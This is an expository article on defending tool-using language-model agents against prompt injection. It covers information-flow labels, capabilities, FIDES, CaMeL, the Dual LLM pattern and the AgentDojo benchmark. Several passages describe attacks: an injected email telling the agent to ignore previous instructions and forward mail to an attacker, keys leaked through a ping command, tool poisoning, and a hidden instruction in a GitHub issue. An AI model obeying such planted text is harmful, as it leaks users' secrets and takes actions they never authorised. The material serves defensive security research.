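# Information-Flow Control, Capabilities and Typed Tool Interfaces for Language-Model Agents

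## Tool-using agents and the guarantees sought

A language-model agent is a program that lets a language model call tools, such as functions that search a mailbox, read a web page, run a command or pay a bill. The user states a task in ordinary language, and the model picks the tool calls to carry it out. The agent works with its user's permissions, so an agent with access to someone's email can send mail in that person's name. It also reads mail from anyone who knows the address. Attackers exploit this combination by planting instructions in text the agent will later read.

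Computer security has long dealt with programs that are not fully trusted but must handle secrets and use privileges. Researchers have begun to apply three of its methods to agents. Information-flow control tracks where data came from and restricts where it may go, capabilities are unforgeable permissions for particular actions, and type systems restrict the form of the data that passes between parts of a program. How much these methods can guarantee is an open question, because a language model chooses the agent's actions, and its output is partly random and can be steered by text in a stranger's email.

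### The agent loop

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) presents FIDES, an agent built at Microsoft, and describes the standard design it modifies. In the standard design, an agent keeps a conversation as a list of messages, including a system message with the developer's instructions and a user message with the task. The surrounding program sends the whole list to the model, along with a description of each available tool and its parameters. If the program can parse part of the model's output as a tool call, with the tool's name and arguments, it runs the tool, appends the result to the list as a new message, and sends the list back to the model. The loop ends when the model produces an ordinary answer instead of a tool call.

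The model never executes anything. It outputs a request, which ordinary code either executes or rejects, so that code is an obvious place to enforce rules. The planner is the part of the agent that decides which tool to call next and with what arguments. In a simple agent, the planner is the only model.

Before each model call, the program flattens the list of messages into a single string, so the model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email as one sequence of tokens. Markers show who sent each message, but the model's tendency to respect them comes only from training.

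### Prompt injection and its two harms

Prompt injection is text that an agent should only read but instead obeys as an instruction. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise recent emails about Project X and send the summary to the user's manager. One email in the inbox tells the reader to ignore previous instructions and send the top email in the mailbox to attacker@evil.com. The model first requests a mailbox read, which adds the attacker's line to the conversation along with the other results. On the next turn, the model sees both the user's request and the attacker's line, and may request a call that mails a private message to the attacker. The basic loop does not distinguish this call from one that sends the summary to the manager, so the program runs it with the user's credentials.

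This is indirect prompt injection, since the attacker never had access to the agent. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks by what the attacker can reach. An external adversary can only alter resources that the agent may later retrieve, such as web pages and documents. In direct prompt injection, the attacker must get text into the agent's own input, for instance by appending it to an otherwise harmless request. Most of the defences under discussion address the indirect kind, because they treat the user's request as the authority on what the agent should do.

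Databases once had a similar problem, in which text typed into a web form could run as a database command. Programmers fixed it with parameterised queries, which make the database engine treat the typed text as data whatever it contains. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against expecting the same fix for language models. A model only predicts the next token, so it has no separate channel for data that a programmer could enforce. David C prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged component that an outsider can cause to misuse its privileges.

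The forwarded email does two kinds of harm: a secret reaches someone who should not have it, and the agent takes an action that its user never authorised. Either harm can also occur without the other. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from Google, several universities and other companies, describes an attack on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. Instructions hidden in a code file led the agent to read secret keys and place them in a `ping` command, and the address lookup that `ping` performs carried the keys to the attacker's server. Claude Code let `ping` run without human approval, as a harmless command, but the harm lay in the data it carried. Conversely, an agent that pays money into an attacker's account may reveal nothing of value, and the payment is then the only harm.

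Confidentiality concerns who may read a piece of data, and an agent preserves it if secrets reach only permitted readers. Integrity concerns who may have influenced a piece of data or an action, and an agent preserves it if only trusted sources influence the actions that matter. Merging two documents affects these properties in opposite ways, because fewer people may read the result and more people may have influenced it.

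Integrity also covers attacks that contain no instructions. Kim and colleagues list malicious data injection, in which an attacker supplies a false value, for example for a sensitive financial parameter, and the agent uses it while doing what the user asked. A model that could perfectly tell instructions from data would still be vulnerable to this attack.

### Who controls what

In Costa and colleagues' threat model, the attacker can tamper with data that tools fetch from untrusted sources and can observe the effects of some tool calls, but cannot observe the exchange between the program and the language model. For example, a search of a corporate database returns trusted, confidential data, while a web search returns untrusted, public data. The attacker may also be able to see the web search, since a visit to a page can show up in the site's analytics. Costa and colleagues treat the user's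 messages, the system message, the tool descriptions and the language model as trusted.

These assumptions leave out some real attacks. Kim and colleagues describe tool poisoning, in which an outsider writes malicious instructions into the name or description of a third-party tool, and the program passes them to the model as documentation. An agent that trusts its tool descriptions has no defense against this attack. Costa and colleagues also exclude side channels, such as the timing of an agent's actions or the length of its network packets.

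Costa and colleagues treat the model as part of the agent's configuration, which they assume the attacker has not altered. They do not expect the model to behave well, and they point out that models make harmful mistakes even when none of the data is malicious. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* more strictly treats the model as an operating system treats an unknown process, without assuming that it resists manipulation or even that it is free of backdoors. The trusted computing base is the set of components that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. For an agent, it includes the operating system, the sandbox, the written policy and the reference monitor, which is the code that checks each requested action against the policy before it runs. If the agent uses information-flow control, the trusted computing base also includes the labels and the code that propagates them.

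### Why a low attack rate is not a guarantee

Much of the work on prompt injection tries to improve the model or clean its input. Developers train models to ignore instructions in tool results, put special markers around external text, or run a detector over each document before it reaches the planner. Results have become very good for the best models. Gray Swan, a security company, publishes the results of its own tests for prompt injection and other hazards in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, compared with 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

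A measured success rate of zero applies only to the attacks and setting tested. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, while Gray Swan's more general test still found a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts. Anthropic, writing about an earlier browser agent, called a 1% success rate a meaningful risk. Attackers can try many times, because emails take little effort to send. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes a hundred attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

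Another weakness of training is that a larger set of attacks can produce a weaker defence, as Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports. Researchers at three universities used two automated tools to collect working injections against a small model, Qwen3-4B, and then retrained the model on each collection. At its worst, the model trained on the larger collection of 7,132 attacks failed against unseen attacks on 19 of 40 deliberately hard tasks, compared with 11 for the model trained on 4,282. Forty tasks is a small test, but the pattern appeared in three of the team's four set-ups. The researchers' explanation is that an attack tool finds a trick that works and then rewords it thousands of times, so training on its output protects against only a few tricks.

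The team's own method rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques. It reduced the average success rate of off-the-shelf injections to below 0.5%, but attackers who rewrote their injections over around 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the hard tasks. Detectors can discard information the user needs. PromptGuard drops every document it flags, and under one attack the agent it protected finished the user's task only 16.19% of the time.

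Attackers who study a defence before attacking it do much better still. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper for the USENIX Security conference, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past 12 published defences. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for the majority.

A guarantee means that no action that breaks the policy will run, whatever the model outputs and whatever the attacker writes, provided that certain stated assumptions hold. An attack rate, by contrast, is an average over the attacks that somebody tried. A reference monitor can support the stronger claim because it checks only the request and any labels on its data against a rule, regardless of the reasons behind the request. The guarantee therefore holds even if the attacker has taken over the planner completely, as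 long as the monitor stops the forbidden calls.

The rule has to be ordinary code for this to work, because an attacker could also manipulate a second language model acting as the judge, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out. Companies already combine the two approaches. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes classifiers that scan incoming text, followed by fixed rules outside the model that limit which web addresses the agent may open. It explains that both are used because no detector catches every injection.

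Guarantees of this kind are narrow. They don't ensure that the policy matches what the user wanted, that results are correct (a malicious email might still cause a blank summary, for example), or that the agent gets anything done. An agent that refuses every tool call satisfies any such policy, so a guarantee means little without a measure of what the agent can still do under it.

### Three methods from computer security

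Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data, carries the labels through every computation and blocks flows that a policy forbids. In the mailbox example, the malicious email enters the conversation with the label "untrusted". Everything the model produces afterwards inherits that label, because nobody can tell which parts of the input shaped the output. A policy that lets only trusted requests trigger outgoing mail then blocks the forwarding, whether or not anyone recognised the attack. It also blocks the summary to the manager, because the model wrote it after reading the same inbox. Much of the research on agents with labels aims to allow legitimate actions like sending this summary without also allowing the attack.

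The classical ideal behind this method is noninterference. For confidentiality, it requires that two runs of an agent that differ only in the secrets it reads look identical to an outside observer. For integrity, it requires that trusted outputs, such as the payments the agent makes, stay the same when only the attacker's text changes. The standard is strict because it also covers implicit flows, in which an observer learns something from which action the agent takes. An agent that books a specialist only after reading a positive test result has revealed the result, even if the booking never mentions it. Costa and colleagues prove a weaker property because they judge full noninterference too restrictive for agents, since it would in effect forbid publicly visible tool calls once the agent had read anything secret. Randomness also makes noninterference harder to apply, because a planner that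 samples its output may act differently in two runs with identical inputs.

A capability is an unforgeable permission for a particular action on a particular resource. Suppose the agent holds one capability to read the inbox and another to send mail to the manager. It cannot write to the attacker, because the program accepts only permissions that it has issued, and text in an email cannot create a new one. This applies the principle of least privilege, under which a component gets only the permissions that its task needs. Capabilities alone do not track which data the agent sends, though, so it could still mail the manager a private medical letter from the same inbox. Someone also has to work out which permissions a task needs when the user has described it only in English.

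A type specifies which values may fill a given slot, and a type checker rejects anything else. Tool interfaces already use types weakly, for example by requiring an email's recipient to be text. A tighter interface might accept only an entry from the user's address book. Types can also restrict how untrusted text reaches the planner. In FIDES, a quarantined model, which reads untrusted data but cannot call tools, can examine an email and return only a yes or no on whether it asks for a meeting. The type cannot ensure that the answer is true, so an attacker may be able to flip it, but a yes or no cannot carry an instruction to the planner.

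### The AgentDojo benchmark

Many of these systems report results on AgentDojo, a test environment from Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024). It simulates four settings: a Slack account, a travel agency, an online bank, and an office workspace with email, a calendar and a cloud drive. In each setting, the agent has tools that read and change the simulated data, some of which contains slots for an attacker's text. A user task is a legitimate request, such as paying the bill in a named file. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same setting. The first version had 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks, which made 629 pairs. Costa and colleagues count 97 user tasks and 36 injection tasks in the version they used.

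Code scores the agent by inspecting its output and the state of the simulated environment. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge. Utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of pairs in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects, and the attack success rate is the share of pairs in which the attacker achieves their goal.

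When Costa and colleagues checked the recorded successes by hand, they found that the scoring code had counted some cases in which the policy had blocked the tool call. AgentDojo also has no security labels, so they added their own. For integrity, they marked as untrusted every data field that at least one injection task targets. This allows a clean comparison between agents, but it fits the labels to the known attacks, and no real deployment comes with a list of the fields attackers will target. Debenedetti and colleagues intended other researchers to add new attacks tailored to each defence. A score against the stock attacks is weak evidence of how well a defence would resist tailored ones.

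Some of the legitimate tasks are hard to allow under any strict policy. One asks the agent to invite Dora to Slack using the email address on her website. The bill-paying task needs payment details that appear only in the file. Both require the agent to act on text that an attacker might have written, so a rule that stops all such text from influencing its actions would block the user's task as well as the attack.

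## Tracking labels through the agent loop

A rule that keeps untrusted text from triggering outgoing mail needs a way to decide what counts as untrusted once an agent has mixed its sources. If a model reads one email from a colleague and another from a stranger and writes a single summary, the summary needs a label too. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) gave a mathematical method for working out such labels in ordinary programs that copy and combine data of different sensitivity, and agents that track labels use it almost unchanged.

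### How labels combine

Denning gives each file or variable a security class, which corresponds to a label. A flow relation specifies where data may move, for example from public to secret but not the reverse. A combining operation, which most later authors call the join and write as ⊔, takes the labels of two pieces of data and returns the label of anything computed from both.

The flow relation must be transitive, because a program that may copy a value from file a to file b, and from b to c, can get around a ban on copying straight from a to c. The join of two labels must be at least as restrictive as each of them, or a program could release a secret by adding zero to it. The join should also be no more restrictive than necessary, because a destination that may receive two values separately could combine them itself. A finite set of labels with an order and a join of this kind, plus a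 lowest label for data that may go anywhere, forms a lattice.

A value computed from a hundred inputs needs only one label. Comparing that label with the destination's gives the same result as checking the hundred inputs one by one.

The smallest useful lattice has two labels, public and secret, and the join is secret if either input is. Costa and colleagues, whose FIDES agent is the main example here, also use a finer lattice in which a label is the set of people who may read the data. Suppose A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another. A text that draws on both might reveal the first document to D or the second to A, so only people on both lists may read it: {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}. Adding a source can remove readers but never add them.

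Denning's paper deals only with confidentiality. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, credit Biba with observing that integrity is the dual of confidentiality, concerned with where data comes from instead of where it goes. An integrity label can be the set of people who may have written the data, and the join of two such labels is their union. If A, B and C could edit one document and B, C and D could edit another, any of the four could have influenced a text that combines them, so its label is {A, B, C} ∪ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C, D}. With only two integrity labels, trusted and untrusted, a single untrusted input makes the result untrusted.

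An agent needs both kinds of label at once. Sandhu (1993), in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, points out that "up" and "down" in a lattice are only conventions. If untrusted is above trusted, as secret is above public, then data may flow upwards in both lattices, and pairs of labels form one larger lattice. Its lowest element is trusted and public, and its highest is untrusted and secret. "Trusted and secret" and "untrusted and public" are between them, and neither is above the other. If an agent combines a trusted, secret sales report with an untrusted, public web page, the resulting text has the highest label and therefore the most restrictions.

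Integrity differs from confidentiality in that, as Sabelfeld and Myers note, a system can damage it without any outside influence, just by computing something wrongly. An agent that misreads a trusted invoice produces a wrong total that is still labelled "trusted", because the label records only who could have influenced the total.

### The planning loop with taint tracking

Costa and colleagues first add labels to the standard agent loop without changing the planner's input, and call the result a basic planner with taint tracking. FIDES improves on it by hiding some data from the planner, but the labels work in much the same way in both.

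The system message and the user's request normally start with the lowest label, trusted and public, and tools label the results they return. A tool result is usually structured, for example as a list of emails that each have a sender, a subject and a body. A label can cover the whole result or a single field and everything beneath it. The basic planner makes little use of field-level labels because it keeps only one label for the whole conversation, the join of the labels of all the messages so far.

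When the program sends the conversation to the model, the answer inherits the conversation's label joined with the label of the tool descriptions, since any part of the input may have influenced the answer. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls finer tracking through a model an open problem and says the only safe assumption at present is that the output carries the combined label of all the inputs. Costa and colleagues accept that this assumption may be stricter than necessary, and other researchers are looking for ways to narrow it. Its advantage is that rewording a text does not remove its label. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep data between requests, applies the same rule to its quarantined model, so a summary of an untrusted email stays untrusted.

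If the answer is a tool call, the call and each of its arguments get the label of that answer, so even a value the user supplied can end up labeled "untrusted". Suppose the user typed the manager's address into the original request, and the model copies it into a call after reading a stranger's email. The copied address is labeled "untrusted" because the model produced it from a conversation that included the stranger's text.

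The policy check comes next, after the model requests the call and before the program runs it. In the formal version of the loop, a failed check ends the run, but products need less drastic responses. Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature announced in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). According to Microsoft's documentation, a developer can have the program return an error to the model or ask the user for approval. The developer can also switch enforcement off and use the log to see what the policy would have stopped.

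If the call passes, the program runs the tool and labels the result with the join of the labels of the call, its arguments, and any stored data the tool may have read. It gives the same label to any stored data the tool may have changed. If an agent reads a stranger's web page and then saves a note, the note is therefore labeled untrusted, and reading it later brings that label back into the conversation. *Kairos* (2026), a system that checks an agent's effects at the boundary with the operating system, has a similar rule for every location the agent writes to, because otherwise an attacker could remove a label by passing text through a file.

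This works only as long as the labels persist. *MemLineage* (2026) reports that FIDES erases its labels at the end of each run, which would let an untrusted note reappear the next day without its label. *MemLineage* instead stores the label with each memory entry.

Costa and colleagues check only tool calls, assuming that showing an answer to the user does no harm. This is wrong if the answer contains a link or an image address that sends data to an outside server when the user's screen displays it. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a post by the FIDES team, suggests treating links to unapproved hosts as public channels. *SPA* checks every item before displaying it and redacts any that fail.

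### Two policies and what each one stops

Labels block nothing by themselves. Costa and colleagues give two basic policies that use them.

The trusted-context rule allows a consequential call, such as a payment or a deletion, to run only if the call and all of its arguments are trusted. In the basic planner, this means the agent must not have read anything untrusted before requesting the call.

Under the permitted-readers rule, a call that sends data may run only if every recipient is already on the data's list of readers. The recipients are the people an email is addressed to, or all the members of a group chat.

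| What the agent tries to do | Trusted-context rule | Permitted-readers rule |
|---|---|---|
| Mail a private letter to an attacker, after reading the attacker's email | Blocks | Blocks |
| Delete the user's calendar, after reading the attacker's email | Blocks | Allows, since no data leaves |
| Mail unreleased sales figures to the wrong colleague, after reading only trusted data | Allows | Blocks |
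| Mail a trusted report to someone on its list of readers | Allows | Allows |

With only the permitted-readers rule in force, an attacker can still take over the agent. The rule prevents data from reaching anyone who lacks the right to see it, but the attacker can have the agent delete files or send a misleading message to a colleague.

The trusted-context rule alone stops attackers from influencing consequential calls, but the agent can still reveal secrets if it has read nothing untrusted. Costa and colleagues compare this to robust declassification, a principle from earlier security research that lets a program release secrets as long as an attacker cannot influence the release. They argue that one can assume any such release is intentional. That seems generous, because their own threat model covers models that misread what the user wanted, and the rule would allow a leak caused by a misreading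 in a trusted context.

The FIDES team's post gives an example of the permitted-readers rule catching a leak that involves no attacker. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. One from Priya previews the quarterly sales figures, and another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but not yet entitled to see them. After the agent has read both emails, the permitted readers of its reply are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the reply may not go to Marco automatically. If Priya had copied Marco in on her email, the result would be {Alex, Marco} and the reply could go out.

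Under both rules, data leaves only if no untrusted text could have prompted the call and every recipient may read the data. This guarantee is strong but demanding, and Microsoft's prototypes relax it. The post's sample policy for sending messages to a Teams channel allows a message if the context is trusted or if every member of the channel may read the content. If neither condition holds, the program asks the user. Injected text therefore cannot leak anything without the user's approval, but it can make the agent send a false message to colleagues.

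### The malicious email, step by step

In the previous section's example, a user asks the agent to summarize recent emails about Project X and send the summary to the manager. Suppose the inbox holds three messages. One is a progress report that a colleague sent to the user and the manager. Another, at the top of the inbox, is a private letter from the user's doctor. The third is from the attacker and contains the instruction to forward the top email to attacker@evil.com.

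1. The conversation starts as trusted and public. The model requests a mailbox read, which inherits that label and passes both rules.
2. The mail tool returns the three messages with their labels. The report has the readers {user, colleague, manager}, the letter {user, doctor} and the attacker's message {user, attacker}. The attacker's message is also untrusted.
3. The program adds the messages to the conversation and joins the labels. Only the user is on all three lists, and one untrusted message is enough to make the whole conversation untrusted. The new label is "untrusted, readable by the user".
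4. The program sends the conversation to the model. Suppose the injection works, and the model requests an email to the attacker with the doctor's letter as its text. The request and its arguments inherit the label from step 3.
5. The policy check fails on both rules. The call is untrusted, and the attacker is not on the list of readers. The program does not send the email.

The attacker could reword the instruction a thousand times and the label would stay the same.

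The legitimate summary for the manager also gets this label and fails both rules, even if it draws only on the colleague's report. Even a blank email from a stranger would make the conversation untrusted and take the manager off the list of readers, so anyone who knows the user's address can stop this agent from sending the summary.

Microsoft's documentation describes an attack that requires two reads. An agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub opens a public report containing a hidden instruction to read a file of passwords and post its contents as a comment. Reading the report changes the conversation's label to untrusted but leaves it public. The agent then reads the password file, which the policy allows because no data has left yet. This read changes the label to private. When the agent tries to post the comment, the check blocks it because the comment tool accepts only public data.

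This outcome depends on the password file having the right label. By default, Microsoft's framework treats unlabelled tool results as untrusted and public. This default is safe for integrity but not for confidentiality, although the documentation presents it as the safe choice. If a developer forgets to label a tool that returns salaries, the framework treats the salaries as public.

### Label creep

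The blocked summary is an example of label creep, in which restrictive labels build up until results are marked too sensitive for their intended purpose. Sabelfeld and Myers gave this in 2003 as the reason labelling data at run time had proved too restrictive for general use.

Much of the difficulty in tracking labels through ordinary programs comes from implicit flows. Suppose a program sets a public flag to 1 if a secret number is odd and otherwise leaves it at 0. When the number is even, the program writes nothing, but anyone who sees the 0 learns that the number is even. A tracker that follows only the steps that ran misses this leak. The simple remedy is to treat everything the program does after reading the secret as secret, so the program's own label can rise but never fall.

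There is also a more direct reason why an agent's label never falls. The program sends the model the whole conversation on every turn, so a web page from the second step is still part of the input at the twentieth. Microsoft lists this as a known limitation of its framework: once an untrusted bug report enters the conversation, the rest of the run is untrusted unless the developer explicitly removes the report.

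ADEPT-50, a 1960s time-sharing system described by Denning, already used this design, giving each process the combined label of every file it had opened. *Flexible Dynamic Information Flow Control in the Presence of Exceptions*, by Stefan, Russo and colleagues, discusses later operating systems that likewise keep a single label for everything in a process's context. Such systems are simple to understand because every value has the label of the context. But that label can rise so far that the program can no longer do anything useful outside itself, a problem called label creep. The paper's own system, LIO, can run a sensitive step in a separate context and return the result in a sealed, labelled container, so the main context's label does not rise. FIDES does something similar with variables.

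The order of steps matters too. An agent can pay a bill using trusted details and then read a stranger's web page, but if it reads the page first, the trusted-context rule blocks the payment. A planner without information about labels can choose the better order only by luck, and *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) identifies this as a cause of avoidable violations.

Some label creep is justified, because the untrusted text did influence the later call. The rest comes from joining the labels of inputs that did not influence it. *Sightline* (2026) uses "label creep" only for this unnecessary part, and removed half of it on an agent built on the small model Qwen3-8B by estimating which inputs had influenced each call.

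### Spreading the work over several agents

Since each conversation has its own label, an obvious remedy is to divide the work among several agents. A banking agent could handle account data and take on the label "secret" while a separate calendar agent stays public. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) investigated how much such design choices can achieve. They modeled agents as points in a network and tasks as randomly generated sets of tool calls, then computed how labels would spread, without running a language model.

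In the simulation, some tool calls depend on the output of others. The program distributes the calls among the agents and marks certain calls as sensitive. An agent that makes a sensitive call, or receives or passes on data with the sensitive label, takes on that label and keeps it for the rest of the task, since nothing can lower a label.

Gregory and colleagues define utility loss as the share of tool calls that either introduce sensitive data or run on an agent that already has the sensitive label. This is a proxy for lost usefulness, because no simulated task fails and a real policy would allow many of the calls counted as lost, such as a search of a private database by an agent that has already read private data.

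Each network was compared with an ideal one, which links exactly the agents that need each other's output, to see how much of the loss comes from the network and how much from the task. In tasks of 4 to 20 calls, one of them sensitive, the gap between the ideal and the less direct networks widened as tasks grew longer.

Gregory and colleagues' main experiment used five tool-calling agents and 1,000 tasks of 20 calls each. It compared nine fixed networks: a full mesh linking every agent to every other, a ring, a star with an orchestrator in the middle, a hierarchy with managers and a supervisor, and five random networks. Networks with a larger share of the possible links lost less utility. The rank correlation between this share, called density, and utility loss was as strong as -0.96.

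Although more links give a label more routes, in a mesh they also let data go straight to the agent that needs it. In a sparse network, data often has to pass through agents that have no use for it, and each of them picks up the label. In line with this explanation, networks with longer average paths between agents lost more, with a correlation of 0.87 when ten calls were sensitive.

A rank correlation over nine networks measures how consistent the ordering is, but the differences were small. With four sensitive calls, the star lost about 5 percentage points more than the ideal network, the hierarchy about 4 and the ring about 3. The mesh did as well as the ideal.

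Using more agents also reduced the loss, because each extra context is another compartment. But adding agents also creates more links that someone has to monitor. A full mesh of 5 agents has 10 links, and one of 20 agents has 190. Gregory and colleagues suggest a random network as a compromise, since one with about 70% fewer links than a mesh came close to the mesh's results.

The loss also fell in every network when the program gave the calls to sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents instead of scattering them. It fell most in the ideal network, so the gap between that network and the others widened.

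Even the ideal network had a substantial loss, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that design alone cannot remove the problem. Part of this loss comes from their measure, which counts a sensitive call as lost wherever it runs. A task with 10 sensitive calls out of 20 therefore has a loss of at least 50%. The comparisons between networks are more informative than the overall level of loss, but nobody has yet checked them on working agents. Gregory and colleagues plan to run that check. They also plan to design ways to safely lower labels as they build up, which their simulation left out.

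## Planning without reading untrusted data

The agent in the malicious-email example lost the right to mail the manager because its planner had read the whole inbox. To have some emails summarised and the summary sent, the planner only needs to be told that the emails exist and who should get the summary. If ordinary code holds the emails and the planner refers to them by name, the attacker's text never enters the conversation, and the conversation's label does not rise.

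### Two models and a controller

The idea comes from *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, a post on a programmer's weblog (Willison, 2023). In Willison's design, an assistant consists of two language models and a controller, which is ordinary software. The privileged model has the tools and takes its input from trusted sources, mainly the user. The quarantined model reads everything else and has no tools, and Willison assumes that it may "go rogue at any moment".

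Suppose a user asks for a summary of the latest email.

1. The controller passes the request to the privileged model, which asks for the latest email under the name `$VAR1`.
2. The controller fetches the email and stores it under that name. The privileged model then asks for a summary of `$VAR1`.
3. The controller puts the email's text into a prompt for the quarantined model and stores the answer as `$VAR2`. It tells the privileged model only that the summary is ready.
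4. The privileged model writes a reply containing the name `$VAR2`, and the controller swaps in the text when it displays the reply.

The privileged model is the planner, and its input is the same whether the email is a newsletter or an attack. An injection can take over the quarantined model, but that model can only return text. Since the text might repeat the injection, the design's central rule is that the quarantined model's free text must never reach the planner, even indirectly.

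Willison doubted that the alternative, asking the user to approve every action, would work, because users would soon click OK without reading. He also called his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the planner removes the protection. An attacker can also use a poisoned summary to trick the user into pasting a block of encoded text into a website to see a funny picture, which leaks private data without any tool call.

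### Committing to the plan first

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes six designs, including Willison's, that give up some generality for security. All six follow the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action. The most restrictive is the action selector, a model that turns a request into one of a fixed list of actions and never sees the results.

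Plan-then-execute allows more. The agent commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted data, then carries them out. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe, it plans one call to read today's calendar and another to email John Doe. An attacker who plants an instruction in a calendar entry cannot add a third call or change the recipient, but can still change the body of the email to anything they like.

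Security engineers say a program has control-flow integrity when it follows only paths set in advance. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) apply the term to agents. An agent's path is its choice and order of tool calls, and only the user's request and other trusted information may determine it.

Control-flow integrity does not protect the arguments of the planned calls. John Doe's address was safe only because it was already in the plan. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that commits to two harmless-looking commands, one that finds files and one that moves them. If the model fills in the arguments after reading a malicious file, the attacker can make it find sensitive documents and move them to a public network drive.

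An agent that commits to a plan early also cannot change it in response to what it finds. An agent that answers questions from a database, for instance, cannot look at a query's results, decide that they are insufficient and try another query. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect this to matter little for an email and calendar assistant, because its choice of actions should rarely depend on untrusted text. The plan still needs some flexibility. For the request "Tell my regular collaborators that I'm on holiday", the number of messages to send depends on what the agent finds in the mailbox.

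### A plan written as a program

Researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out that Willison's two models leave the arguments unprotected as well. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, accepts the criticism and retells their example. A user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and mentions that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The planner, which never sees the notes, asks the quarantined model for the address and sends the document to whatever address comes back. An attacker who can write in the notes can substitute another address, and the document goes there even though the planner did what the user asked.

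The DeepMind researchers' answer is CaMeL. Its privileged model writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python, working from the user's request alone. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, an extension of the system, give an example along these lines:

```
messages = read_channel("general")
address  = ask_quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", messages, EmailAddress)
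send_message(address, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and labels every value with its sources and who may read it. The literature on CaMeL (short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning") calls these labels capabilities, although they are not unforgeable permissions in the older sense. The messages are untrusted because they come from a channel where outsiders may post. The address is also untrusted because the quarantined model derived it from the messages. The text of the reminder comes from the plan, so it stays trusted.

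Before the interpreter runs the last line, it passes the call, its arguments and their labels to a policy, a Python function that returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. A policy that accepts only trusted recipients denies the call, and the program can then ask the user to confirm the address.

Unlike the basic planner, CaMeL labels each value separately, so a tainted value affects only the values computed from it. The design also helps with privacy because the company that hosts the planner's model sees the user's request but none of the emails. Willison points out that the quarantined model has the easier task, so it could be a small model on the user's own machine.

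Someone has to write and maintain the policies, and Willison worries about leaving that to ordinary users. Another weakness is that CaMeL applies a policy only when the program reaches the call it covers. In an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, a security team requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network. If the planner omits the approval step, CaMeL detects the omission only when the program tries to disconnect the computer, after running the entire analysis that led up to it. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) demonstrates that the label tracking also leaks information where a program branches on a secret.

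### Hiding only what would raise the label

FIDES keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which the planner chooses one tool call at a time. After each call, the labels on the result determine how much of it the planner sees.

What Costa and colleagues call a variable-passing planner puts every tool result into a variable and sees only the variable's name. This hides more than necessary, because much of what tools return is harmless. FIDES hides a result only when showing it would raise the conversation's label. Let ℓ be the label of the result and c the label of the conversation. If ℓ ⊑ c, meaning that ℓ is no more restrictive than c, then adding the result leaves the conversation's label unchanged (c ⊔ ℓ = c), and FIDES shows it. Otherwise FIDES stores the result and its label in a new variable, and the planner sees only the name.

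The program applies this test to each field separately. The planner might receive the dates and amounts from a list of bank transactions, with a variable name in place of each description. The conversation's label is the same as if FIDES had hidden every field, so the policies offer the same protection. Once a conversation is untrusted, there is no reason to keep other untrusted public data out of it.

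When the planner requests a call, FIDES replaces any variable names in the arguments with the stored contents. The call has the conversation's label, but each substituted argument keeps its own label. A policy for a messaging tool can therefore require a trusted call and a trusted recipient while allowing an untrusted message.

A planner can complete some tasks by handling untrusted data only through variable names. In one run that Costa and colleagues reproduce, the user asked an agent to find the Slack channel with the fewest messages and add Alice to it. The planner received the channel names as variables and requested the messages in each channel. It got back lists with variables in place of every sender and text. One list was empty, so the planner added Alice to that channel without seeing its name. An outsider allowed to post could still have changed the outcome, because the labels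 covered the messages' contents but not their number.

The same method lets the summary for the manager pass the integrity check. The planner fetches the three emails as variables, has the quarantined model summarise them, and addresses the result to the manager. The conversation and the address the user typed are both still trusted. Confidentiality is harder, because the summary inherits the restrictions on the doctor's letter. The policy Costa and colleagues tested for outgoing email allows a trusted call even when the recipient is not on the list of readers, so the email goes out. If an injection made the quarantined model copy the doctor's letter into the summary, the manager would receive it.

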